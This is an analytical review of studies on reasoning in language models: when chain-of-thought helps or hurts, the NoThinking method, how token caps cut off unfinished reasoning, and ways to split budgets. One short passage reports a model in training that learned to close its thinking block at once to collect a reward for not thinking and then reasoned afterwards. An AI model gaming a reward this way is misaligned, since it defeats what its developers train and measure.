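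Reasoning hurt performance on all three tasks. On the grammar task, GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% and Claude 3 Opus from 70.7% to 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that didn't get worse. All six models tested on faces lost accuracy, although one drop was too small to be significant. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds to learn the vehicle labels with direct answers and 12.5 with reasoning. With reasoning, its score stalled at eight out of ten, which is what it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. A prompt to match licence plates fixed this, so the model could reach the right answers by reasoning but tended to use the wrong strategy.

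The most widely quoted result is a 36.3-point drop on the grammar task, which comes from comparing two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of 440 problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same sample with direct answers. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o because they couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning. The two models were trained differently, so the drop can't all be attributed to reasoning.

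GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points, on the full set of 4,400 problems, is better evidence. The gap may be wider on the smaller sample. Liu and colleagues report 62.5% for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning in a follow-up test and compare it with the 94.0%. If both figures come from the same sample, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 31 points on that sample.

The other three tasks did not show the losses seen in people:

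| Task | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether two statements contradict each other | Explaining how both could be true makes people worse | GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset; Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus fell by 4 to 5 points |
| Match the water levels in two tilted cups | People do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words | No significant difference |
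| Choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features | Deliberating leads to worse choices | Mostly gains, up to 15 points |

Liu and colleagues had expected reasoning to do less harm here. Models have seen a lot of formal logic in training, they have no bodily sense of movement for reasoning to disrupt, and they can reread a long list that a person would forget. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse on the apartment task when it reasoned, mainly because it often failed to give a final answer.

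Human failures are therefore only a rough guide, but the tasks chosen from them still showed larger losses than an ordinary collection of tasks would. When the researchers drew 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' results, none had an average loss as large as the one on the chosen tasks. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether the explanation for the grammar task extends to tests of unconscious social bias, and found important limits.

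### Asking for reasoning that is already there

Like Liu and colleagues with o1-preview, researchers often find it hard to remove a reasoning model's reasoning, though they can easily ask for more. Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tried asking for more in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (June 2025). They ran every question in GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, 25 times with each prompt. Besides average accuracy, they counted how many questions a model got right every time, at least 90% of the time, and more than half the time.

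For models without built-in reasoning, asking for step-by-step thinking instead of a direct answer raised average accuracy, by about 4 points for GPT-4o mini and 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also made answers more variable, so some models had fewer questions that they got right in every one of 25 runs. For reasoning models, the same request raised accuracy by about 3 points for o3-mini and o4-mini, lowered it by about 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made responses take 20% to 80% longer.

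Reasoning models think before they respond whether or not the prompt asks them to, so both prompts produced reasoning. The small gains for these models therefore show only that the extra instruction added little. Measuring the value of the reasoning itself requires running the same model without it, as Zhang and colleagues did in their tests with an empty block.

A model may not think even when thinking is turned on. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) allowed two Claude models to think and set the effort to high, because lower settings had produced almost no thinking in a pilot. Haiku 5.5 then thought in 99% of calls, but Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 31%. In a comparison of Sonnet with thinking on and off, most of the responses with thinking on would therefore contain no thinking either.

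### When reasoning adds little or does harm

Reasoning tokens can't improve accuracy much when a model already gets nearly everything right without them. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the letters of a string, such as checking whether it is a palindrome. On four tasks that Gemma 4 31B already got almost entirely right, its results were nearly identical with and without thinking. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models sometimes write tens or hundreds of times as much as other models on trivial problems, for a marginal gain.

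Reasoning tokens also help little on problems far beyond a model's ability, such as Apple's largest puzzles or, for the smallest models, the fitness-tracker questions. On problems of intermediate difficulty, longer reasoning helps only up to a point. According to the survey, many studies have found that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls.

Tasks that depend on recognising something rather than working it out tend to gain less. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) compared thinking and instruction-tuned versions of models on questions about images. Thinking often helped in mathematics, physics and engineering, but not systematically in literature, history or art. The face task in Liu and colleagues' study is a more extreme case, where describing a face in words left out what distinguished it from others.

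Reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct first answer. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions about everyday situations, found that thinking helped with questions about what people mean but hurt on some about simple physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. On *SyntaxBench*, with one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and lower with it. The paper attributes the drop to less consistent answer formatting, so part of it may come from the scoring.

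*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people believe, and found that they failed more often when their reasoning was longer. Question difficulty could explain this, since harder questions also lead to longer reasoning. But limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the length partly caused them.

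Finally, reasoning doesn't correct a weakness that the model doesn't detect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much a convincing description of a study's methods increased the study's influence on a model. The effect was 0.53 with thinking and 0.48 without for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.33 with thinking and 0.35 without for Haiku 4.5. With or without thinking, figures that only looked sound influenced the models about as much as a plausible method did.

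*HalluWorld* (2026) tests whether models make false statements about a simulated world. Claude Opus 4.6 made false statements 5.9% of the time without thinking and 6.4% of the time with it. The rate changed more on some types of question. With thinking, it fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on one type and rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on another.

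## The argument that thinking can be skipped at low budgets

Most of the comparisons so far gave models enough tokens to finish reasoning. When tokens are scarce, a thinking block may be a poor use of them. Wenjie Ma and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Allen Institute for AI made this argument in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (April 2025) and introduced the NoThinking method to test it.

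### One dummy sentence

With NoThinking, the researchers fill in the thinking block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model continues from the closing marker, so it starts with the solution. This takes no extra training, but it requires control over the start of the response, which Ma and colleagues didn't have for closed commercial models.

One of the paper's examples comes from the 2024 AIME. Two numbers x and y, both greater than 1, satisfy log<sub>x</sub>(y<sup>x</sup>) = log<sub>y</sub>(x<sup>4y</sup>) = 10, and the model has to find xy. With its thinking block, the model wrote 6,099 tokens. It found the answer, 25, early on, then tried x = y = 5, which failed, and searched for x and y numerically before returning to 25. With NoThinking, it wrote 373 tokens. It rewrote the equations as log<sub>x</sub>(y) = 10/x and log<sub>y</sub>(x) = 5/(2y), then got 25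 because the two logarithms are reciprocals.

The main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers used Qwen-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with the same architecture. They also ran 7B and 14B versions of the reasoning model on the AIME. The seven benchmarks were:

- **Contest mathematics:** AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the easier AMC 2023, and the mathematics part of OlympiadBench
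- **Programming:** LiveCodeBench
- **Formal proof:** MiniF2F and ProofNet, where the model writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step

### Results without and with a cap

Without a token cap, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than thinking. It was about as accurate as thinking on the two proof benchmarks at every number of attempts. On the other five benchmarks, it was less accurate with one attempt (pass@1) but caught up as the number of attempts rose to 16 or 64.

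Ma and colleagues call the proof result surprising and leave the explanation open. The prompts may partly explain it. In their ProofNet example, the model's thinking refers to "the proof provided earlier", so the prompt seems to have included a proof in ordinary language. If other prompts did too, the model had less planning to do in its thinking block. The ProofNet problems were also very hard. Full thinking solved only 5.5% of them, so skipping it could not have lowered the score by much.

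The researchers then compared the methods at similar token use on the other five benchmarks, using budget forcing, which makes a model answer once it reaches a token cap. On AMC 2023, at about 700 tokens, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking scored 28.9%. Below about 3,000 tokens, NoThinking was generally ahead at every number of attempts. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking was ahead with one attempt (pass@1), but NoThinking was ahead with two or more.

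LiveCodeBench was an exception, with thinking ahead at pass@1 even with few tokens, probably because NoThinking hardly shortened the responses. The abstract's claim that NoThinking outperforms thinking across all seven datasets at equal token use is therefore too broad.

### Many short attempts instead of one long one

The results for several attempts suggest a different way to spend tokens. Instead of waiting for one long response, a user could generate many short ones at the same time and pick one. This works best when software can check the answers, as Lean does for proofs:

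| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Latency, in tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | One response with full thinking | 34.8% | 7,767 | 743,956 |
| MiniF2F | Several NoThinking attempts | 36.4% | 1,200 | 190,349 |
| ProofNet | One response with full thinking | 5.5% | 10,178 | 604,507 |
| ProofNet | Several NoThinking attempts | 6.9% | 1,413 | 145,921 |

NoThinking used about a quarter of the tokens and cut latency by a factor of 6.5 to 7.2, with latency measured as the number of tokens in the longest response rather than in seconds. The method needs enough hardware to run the attempts in parallel. The latency saving may also be smaller for a typical response. Thinking used 743,956 tokens on the 244 problems in MiniF2F's test set, or about 3,050 per response, which is 2.5 times NoThinking's latency rather than 6.5 times.

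Without a checker, a high pass@k isn't enough, because the user still has to know which attempt is right. Ma and colleagues tried three ways of choosing. The simplest was a majority vote. The second picked the response in which the model was most confident, measured by how far its token probabilities were from uniform. The third was a vote weighted by confidence rank. The response ranked r out of N got a weight of √(N − r + 1), so with 64 responses the top one would count eight times as much as the last.

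| Benchmark and cap | Method | At least one correct | Majority vote | Most confident response | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | Thinking | 73.3% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| | NoThinking | 77.3% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | Thinking | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| | NoThinking | 53.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | Thinking | 92.5% | 77.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
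| | NoThinking | 95.0% | 77.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench, 3,000 | Thinking | 69.4% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 58.5% |
| | NoThinking | 71.2% | 55.5% | 49.9% | 55.8% |

On AIME 2025, NoThinking led by 13.7 points when only one of the attempts had to be correct, but by 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30, when the answer was chosen by vote. When the most confident response was chosen instead, thinking scored higher on all four benchmarks. Of these two selection methods, only confidence worked for LiveCodeBench, because equivalent programs rarely match word for word and so can't be put to a vote. NoThinking gained less from parallel attempts there.

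The paper's most striking speed claim is that parallel NoThinking scored 55.8% on OlympiadBench at a ninth of the latency of a single response with full thinking, which scored 54.1%. But thinking scored 58.5% with the same cap of 3,000 tokens and the same weighted vote. On this benchmark, the gain over a single long response came from running many capped attempts and didn't require skipping the thinking. NoThinking did better at smaller caps, scoring 49.6% at 1,000 tokens, compared with 33.1% for thinking at 800.

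Parallel attempts without a checker save time but not necessarily tokens. Sixty-four attempts of 1,000 tokens each use 64,000 tokens, several times as many as one long response, but fewer attempts may be enough. *The Coupling Tax* reports that a majority vote over five non-thinking responses from Qwen3-8B scored 76.6% on MATH500 with 2,685 tokens in total, while a single thinking response, capped at 4,096 tokens, scored 71.0% with 2,567. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 94.6% when it had enough tokens to finish thinking, using about twice as many.

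It isn't clear why NoThinking gains more from repeated attempts. Ma and colleagues measured how varied the answers to each question were and found no consistent difference in average variety between NoThinking and thinking. Variety was more uniform across questions with NoThinking, which they suggest may help, but on OlympiadBench the two modes were almost equally uniform.

### From these results to "thinking is unnecessary"

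The results can seem to support a much larger conclusion:

1. NoThinking removes the model's reasoning.
2. Both methods used the same number of tokens.
3. NoThinking was more accurate.
4. Reasoning models therefore don't need to think.

Ma and colleagues don't claim this much, but their title and abstract make it easy to think they do. Each step of the argument has problems.

### The reasoning moves into the solution

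The 373-token solution to the logarithm problem contains every step needed to reach the answer. NoThinking removed the search, the failed guesses and the checks, but the model still wrote out its reasoning.

In the published examples, the NoThinking prompt for the logarithm problem also included an instruction to answer "directly without any thinking process", while the thinking prompt included an instruction to reason carefully, step by step. Some of the token savings may therefore come from these instructions rather than the dummy sentence.

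*The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested NoThinking on the same 32B model and two smaller ones, but prompted the models to reason step by step in both conditions. The limit was 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Benchmark | Thinking | Tokens | NoThinking | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MATH500 | 93.0% | 4,100 | 78.0% | 781 |
| 7B | AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 15,024 | 26.7% | 1,352 |
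| 32B | MATH500 | 94.0% | 3,462 | 94.2% | 3,550 |
| 32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 11,155 | 60.0% | 13,933 |
| 32B | GPQA Diamond | 62.1% | 6,690 | 62.6% | 6,576 |

With NoThinking, the 32B model kept its accuracy on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond because it kept reasoning, and on the AIME it wrote more than it did with thinking on. Tan and colleagues suggest that reasoning is so ingrained in the model that it starts again after the closing marker. The 7B model wrote much less, and its accuracy fell by 13 to 15 points on the two mathematics benchmarks. Ma and colleagues saw large token savings on the 32B model while Tan and colleagues saw almost none, probably because their prompts differed, though nobody has tested the prompts side by side.

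*When to Continue Thinking* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can recover reasoning steps after researchers suppress the thinking block. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) reviews attempts to train models to skip the block when they can. In one attempt, the model learned to close the block immediately, which earned the extra reward for not thinking, and then to think after it. In another, which set no limit on length, responses without the block were nearly as long as those with it.

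In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models really stop writing out their working. They examined the text that six models wrote around their answers, and used GPT-5.5 to judge whether it contained an actual step of inference or just a restatement or a phrase such as "The answer is". GPT-5.5's judgments matched those of human annotators 98.8% of the time. With thinking turned off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions.

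Lei and colleagues then strictly instructed the models to give only the answer. Across the five models whose thinking users can turn off completely, the share of open-ended responses that contained only the answer rose from almost zero to about 40%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points. More than half of the responses still contained other text, so removing all of it might lower accuracy further. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, accuracy changed little. The open-ended result is hard to reconcile with the idea that NoThinking works because reasoning is unnecessary.

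### Equal averages, unequal limits

Ma and colleagues ran NoThinking first and recorded its average token use. They then capped thinking slightly below that average, because thinking responses are more likely to reach the cap. This makes average token use roughly equal, so the two methods can be compared fairly on what a user pays.

The comparison doesn't give each problem the same limit, though. NoThinking can use 300 tokens on an easy problem and 1,500 on a hard one, while thinking has to stop at about 700 on both. On AMC 2023, the lowest listed cap is 700 tokens for thinking and 1,600 for NoThinking. In the 700-token comparison, some NoThinking responses were therefore probably more than twice as long as any thinking response could be. The extra tokens would have gone to the longest solutions, which tend to be for the hardest problems.

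Thinking was also at a disadvantage because the model had learned to reason for thousands of tokens, but the software stopped it after 700. The test therefore compared a complete short solution with the beginning of a long one. A model trained to think briefly might do better than both.

### Where the accuracy advantage ends

At pass@1, the 32B model did better with NoThinking only on contest mathematics, and that advantage ended between 3,000 and 3,500 tokens. On the AIME at matched token use, NoThinking was ahead from the first attempt with the 7B model, but with the 14B model it started behind and caught up only with more attempts.

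Low-budget scores were also far below what the model could reach. On AIME 2025, with a cap of 4,000 tokens, a weighted vote over NoThinking responses got 40.0% right. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 66.7% with single full-thinking responses that averaged 11,155 tokens, although those tests seem to have used only 15 problems.

The best independent support for the low-budget result comes from *The Coupling Tax*, which used the built-in non-thinking mode of newer Qwen models instead of the dummy sentence. On MATH500 with a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 68.4% without thinking and 54.8% with it. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 68.6% without thinking and 71.0% with it. Larger models needed a higher cap before thinking helped. On GSM8K at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B still scored 98.0% without thinking and 87.5% with it. The abstract also mentions a replication on a DeepSeek model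 based on Llama, but that model has no non-thinking mode, and the test only measured how cutting its thinking short hurt its performance.

Results look very different when the token budget is large enough for the model to finish thinking. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used NoThinking as a baseline for its own method. The table shows accuracy, with average token counts in brackets.

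| Model | AMC 2023: thinking | NoThinking | AIME 2024: thinking | NoThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% (7,542) | 72.5% (4,265) | 73.3% (14,142) | 46.7% (7,980) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% (6,366) | 80.8% (3,805) | 70.0% (15,161) | 34.7% (6,200) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% (6,424) | 59.5% (1,240) | 81.3% (12,720) | 25.3% (2,511) |

When tokens aren't scarce, skipping the thinking block may lower accuracy by these 9 to 56 points. The losses are consistent with the low-budget result, because thinking used far more tokens.

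The comparison is also uneven, because Wang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for thinking but only 10,000 for NoThinking. QwQ-32B averaged 7,980 tokens on the AIME with NoThinking, so many of its responses must have reached or come close to the limit. Part of its loss may therefore come from running out of tokens while still reasoning outside the thinking block. That can't be the main explanation for Qwen3-32B, which averaged only 2,511 tokens. Unlike the other two models, it has a trained non-thinking mode.

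Their own method keeps the thinking block but stops the model from writing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". On the same two benchmarks, this cut token use by 13% to 30% and changed accuracy by −2 to +6 points. Much of the self-checking was apparently unnecessary for these models, even though removing the whole block hurt performance. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating larger ones, lost more accuracy from the same change, especially on harder problems.

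### Thinking during training

Even where NoThinking does better than thinking, part of the model's ability comes from long reasoning. DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples generated by a model that reasons at length, so it learned to write solutions from examples where the thinking came first. Qwen-32B-Instruct, which had no such training, was much less accurate than NoThinking on both AIME sets, LiveCodeBench and the proof benchmarks. On AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, it caught up when it had enough attempts.

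The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the training contributed. It does suggest that a model can skip some thinking when it answers because it has already learned from thinking during training.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a thinking block is not always required for high performance, and that NoThinking is a strong baseline when tokens or time are limited. Their evidence supports this for contest mathematics at low token counts and for proofs that software can check. When limited to about 700 tokens on an AMC problem, this model does better if it writes a solution straight away than if it starts a long chain of thought that gets cut off.

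## How a token limit penalises unfinished reasoning

*The Coupling Tax* (May 2026), by Wenhua Nie of National Taiwan University and colleagues, measures how much accuracy models lose when a token cap cuts off their reasoning. The reasoning and the answer share one cap, which is the "coupling" in the title. The reasoning comes first, so a long chain of thought can use up the tokens the answer needs.

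The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems in thinking and non-thinking modes, with the same token cap for both. With a cap of 512 tokens, non-thinking mode scored 93.1% and thinking mode 56.9%, even though thinking mode used about three times as many tokens on average (460 against 152).

### Finished and unfinished responses

Under a cap, some thinking-mode responses finish and the rest stop partway. Let F be the share that finish, c the accuracy of the finished responses and u the accuracy of the unfinished ones. Overall accuracy is then

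accuracy = F × c + (1 − F) × u

At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the 62.6% that didn't finish, 31.8% were correct:

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

About 493 responses finished, and 488 of them were correct. About 826 ran out of tokens, and 263 of them were still marked correct, which can happen because the scoring program falls back on the last number in the text. At a cap of 256 tokens, the few responses that finished were all correct, but overall accuracy was 18.0%.

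Non-thinking responses lose accuracy in the same way, but at lower token limits. On a subset of 200 problems, non-thinking mode scored 94.0% at 512 tokens, 54.5% at 128 and 3.0% at 32. A direct answer fits easily within 32 tokens, so the model must have been writing out its working, although the paper calls this a direct-answer mode.

### The crossover budget

Thinking mode catches up at the cap where its accuracy equals that of non-thinking mode, N:

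F × c + (1 − F) × u = N

Solving for F gives the share of responses that have to finish:

F = (N − u) / (c − u)

The crossover budget is the token limit at which the required share of responses finishes. With the 512-token figures, that share is (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or about 91%. If unfinished responses were never correct, it would be 93.1 / 99.0, or 94%.

The longest responses therefore determine the cap at which thinking mode becomes as accurate as non-thinking mode. Qwen3-8B's median thinking response on GSM8K was about 540 tokens long, but the two modes only matched at a cap of 2,048, when 92.8% of responses finished. At that cap, thinking mode still used almost five times as many tokens on average.

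### Results by cap and task

Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH500 and on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The five tasks have 1,187 questions in total and involve logic, dates, causes and tracking objects. All the results in this table are for Qwen3-8B:

| Cap | GSM8K: non-thinking | Thinking | MATH500: non-thinking | Thinking | BIG-Bench Hard: non-thinking | Thinking |
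|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 16.6% | 4.2% | 49.9% | 16.6% |
| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 6.2% | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| 1,024 | – | – | 59.8% | 18.0% | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| 2,048 | about 93% | about 93% | 68.4% | 54.8% | 75.1% | 86.0% |
| 4,096 | – | – | 68.6% | 71.0% | – | – |

As the token limit rises, non-thinking mode stops improving once its responses fit within the limit, while thinking mode continues to improve. On BIG-Bench Hard, thinking mode scored 33 points lower than non-thinking mode at 256 tokens and 11 points higher at 2,048.

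The token limit at which thinking mode overtakes non-thinking mode varies between the five tasks. On a task that involves tracking three objects through a series of swaps, non-thinking mode got 88.8% right at 256 tokens and thinking mode got 0.8%. At 2,048 tokens, thinking mode led by 99.2% to 94.8%. On date questions, thinking mode was 16 points ahead at 1,024 tokens and about 30 ahead at 2,048. On questions about causes, it was still 3.7 points behind at 2,048.

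On MATH500, the crossover seems to lie between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but the lead at 4,096 is only 2.4 points, or 12 problems out of 500. Results also varied between runs. At the 2,048-token cap, thinking mode scored 54.8% on one type of graphics processor and 44.0% on another. Nie and colleagues attribute differences of 5 to 10 points to rounding, which varies with the hardware. But the average response rose from 1,706 to 1,978 tokens, so something else may have changed too.

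Other studies leave little doubt that thinking mode scores higher on MATH500 when it has enough tokens. When Yang and colleagues gave the same model room to finish, thinking mode scored 11 points higher than non-thinking mode. Both modes did much better there than in *The Coupling Tax*, where non-thinking mode levelled off below 70%. Truncation can't explain that difference, so it probably comes from the prompts, the decoding method or the scoring.

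### Larger models or newer ones?

Nie and colleagues also report that larger models lose more accuracy under a token cap. They base this on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and tested Qwen3-32B separately on fewer problems. The table shows all four models on GSM8K with a 512-token cap.

| Model | Non-thinking | Thinking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 56.9% | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (120 problems) | 98.3% | 60.0% | 38.3 |
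| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2% | 15.5% | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 18.4% | 77.1 |

Model size makes almost no difference to the gap within either the Qwen3 or the Qwen3.5 generation. Qwen3-32B's thinking mode matched its non-thinking mode once the cap reached 2,048 tokens, the same cap as for Qwen3-8B, although the 32B test had only 40 problems. The gap doubles from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, even between models of similar size, because the newer models write longer chains of thought. The median GSM8K response was 540 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 993 for Qwen3.5-9B.

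Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B finished only 147 of 200 GSM8K problems. It got 144 of those right, but only 31 of the 53 it didn't finish.

A given cap therefore hurts a model more if the model tends to write more. Marie (2026), in *Reasoning Budgets vs. Structured CoT*, reports that Gemma 4 often reasons for fewer than 20,000 tokens, while Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 can easily exceed 100,000. Conversation takes far fewer tokens. On the conversation benchmarks in *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), thinking raised the average output from 344 to about 1,270 tokens for Gemma-4-31B and from 372 to about 2,050 for Qwen-3.6-27B. Scores improved on most of the benchmarks. A cap of 2,048 tokens would probably still cut off many of the Qwen responses.

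### Whether the explanation is a tautology

Unsurprisingly, a response scores badly when it stops before the answer. The formula is also just a weighted average, so it will always reproduce the results it comes from, including the 56.9%. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the formula is useful because it identifies what to measure, so developers can estimate the crossover without running a model at every cap.

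The formula can be tested by predicting accuracy at a token limit that supplied none of its inputs. Using BIG-Bench Hard results at 512 tokens, it predicted accuracy to within 4.3 points at 1,024 tokens and 0.8 points at 2,048. With trial runs of 50 GSM8K problems, the typical error was 3.5 points. On MATH500, however, the prediction from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens was about 12 points too low, because it held the accuracy of unfinished responses constant when it actually rose from 17.8% to 36.5%.

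Despite errors of this size, we can still tell when a cap is far too low, but we can't reliably locate a crossover when the two modes are only a few points apart.

Nearly all of non-thinking mode's 36.2-point lead on GSM8K at 512 tokens comes from problems on which thinking ran out of tokens. Thinking mode finished its response on 37.4% of the problems, and 99.0% of those responses were correct. Many would have been wrong if thinking made the model reason worse. Non-thinking mode could have scored at most one point higher on these problems, which would account for at most 0.4 points of its overall lead.

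### Easier problems finish first

The 99.0% figure doesn't measure how accurate the unfinished responses would have been with more tokens. Short chains of thought mostly come from easy problems, which the model is likely to get right anyway. On MATH500 at 2,048 tokens, thinking mode scored 81.4% on the easiest of the five levels and 21.6% on the hardest.

In two other results from the paper, accuracy was well below 99% even when responses finished. On MATH500, only 78.7% of the responses that finished within 2,048 tokens were correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B finished almost all of its GSM8K responses within 1,024 tokens but was only 63.8% accurate, so a higher cap would have made little difference to its score.

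Nie and colleagues discuss this selection effect in an appendix. A fairer method is to compare the two modes on the same problems, separately for those where thinking finished and those where it didn't. They give a formula for this and report that it leads to the same conclusions, but they don't give the figures. The most direct check is to raise the cap until nearly every response finishes. Their MATH500 runs stop well short of that. In one experiment at 4,096 tokens, reasoning was still unfinished on 157 of the 500 problems.

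### Greedy decoding

Nie and colleagues used greedy decoding, without random sampling, for their main runs. Qwen, which developed Qwen3-8B, tells users on the model's page not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can lower performance and cause "endless repetitions", and repeats the warning in its general documentation. It gives no such warning for non-thinking mode, though it recommends sampling in both modes, at a temperature (a setting for how random the choice of token is) of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. It also recommends allowing 32,768 output tokens for most questions, eight times the highest cap in these experiments.

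Greedy decoding could therefore exaggerate the penalty. A model that repeats itself uses up its tokens without getting closer to an answer, so fewer responses finish and the crossover moves to a higher cap.

The researchers tested this on 200 GSM8K problems at a temperature of 0.7 with a cap of 256 tokens. Thinking mode scored 5.0% and non-thinking mode scored 62.0%, so the gap isn't limited to greedy decoding. But the cap was too low to test for repetition, since almost no thinking response finishes within 256 tokens under either decoding method. Repetition would matter most at 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, where the crossovers occur.

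Non-thinking mode had scored 89.0% on 200 problems with greedy decoding, using an average of 140 tokens. In this test, which used sampling, it scored 27 points lower and averaged 216 tokens. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.7 for this mode, so such a large drop suggests that another setting was different.

Ma and colleagues used sampling in their NoThinking experiments and also found that skipping the thinking block helped at low token caps. The general pattern is therefore reliable, but the exact crossover budgets for the Qwen models remain uncertain.

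### Separate budgets for reasoning and answer

The formula suggests that thinking mode would do better under a cap if more responses finished or if more of the unfinished ones gave correct answers.

In a GSM8K experiment, Nie and colleagues stopped the thinking after 256 tokens and gave the unfinished text to non-thinking mode, which had up to 256 more tokens to answer. This raised accuracy from 18.0% with thinking alone to 67.6%. It used 263 tokens on average, only 8 more than thinking alone, so the second step usually added little more than the answer. Non-thinking mode by itself scored 87.0%. About 50 points of the 69-point gap between the two modes therefore came from missing answers, and the other 19 from reasoning that hadn't got far enough or a second step that didn't continue it.

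The researchers draw a different conclusion from another run, in which thinking mode had 512 tokens, with the last 256 reserved for the answer. It did no better than an ordinary 512-token run, so they conclude that the problem is the quality of short reasoning rather than missing answers. But the two runs have identical results, with 56.0% accuracy, an average of 460 tokens and 62.6% of responses at the cap. The reserve probably never took effect, because nearly all responses contain more than 256 tokens of thinking, and a working reserve would have changed at least one of these figures.

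For MATH500, they built a fuller method with three steps:

1. Non-thinking mode tries the problem with up to 512 tokens. If it finishes, the software accepts its answer.
2. If it doesn't finish, thinking mode gets up to 4,096 tokens.
3. If the thinking doesn't finish either, non-thinking mode reads the partial reasoning and gets up to 256 tokens to answer.

This method scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for thinking under a single 4,096-token cap, and used slightly fewer output tokens on average (2,401 against 2,567). The 3-point gain is weak evidence for separate budgets. The 95% confidence interval for the 74.0% score (70.0% to 77.7%) includes 71.0%. The method could also use up to 4,864 tokens on a difficult problem, which is more than the single cap allowed. The first step accounts for some of the gain, because the same method without the third step scored 71.8%.

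The evidence is stronger when more reasoning is unfinished. With 2,048 thinking tokens, the third step raised accuracy from 55.0% to 67.2%, but non-thinking mode alone scored 68.4% with the same limit. With 4,096 thinking tokens, a 512-token answer budget and a second try when the first answer was unclear, the method scored 78.8%. A matched version without the separate answer step scored 72.4%. For Qwen3.5-27B, which has longer reasoning chains, a separate answer budget raised accuracy from 45.0% to 79.5% on samples of 200 problems.

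Nie and colleagues argue that switching modes matters more than adding tokens, because thinking mode would use the extra tokens to keep thinking. Given the partial reasoning from 64 unfinished MATH500 responses, non-thinking mode answered correctly 68.8% of the time. A program that searched the same text for an answer found the right one 37.5% of the time. Budget forcing would be a fairer comparison, because it also makes the model answer.

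Output token counts leave out the partial reasoning that the model reads again as input. In the 78.8% version, this added an average of 1,286 input tokens per problem to the 2,645 output tokens.

### Reasoning in fewer words

The methods so far either skip the thinking block or interrupt it. A third option is to have the model reason briefly from the start. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Chain of Draft* by prompting the model to reason step by step in at most five words per step. In one example, the model has to work out how many lollipops someone gave away if they started with 20 and have 12 left. It writes "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8" and then the answer.

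The table shows their results on GSM8K, with average output tokens in brackets. None of these models has a thinking block.

| Model and prompt | Direct answer | Short drafts | Full chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 53.3% (1) | 91.1% (44) | 95.4% (205) |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 56.9% (2) | 84.4% (76) | 94.8% (278) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 64.6% (1) | 91.4% (40) | 95.8% (190) |
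| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 61.9% (5) | 65.5% (74) | 90.4% (249) |
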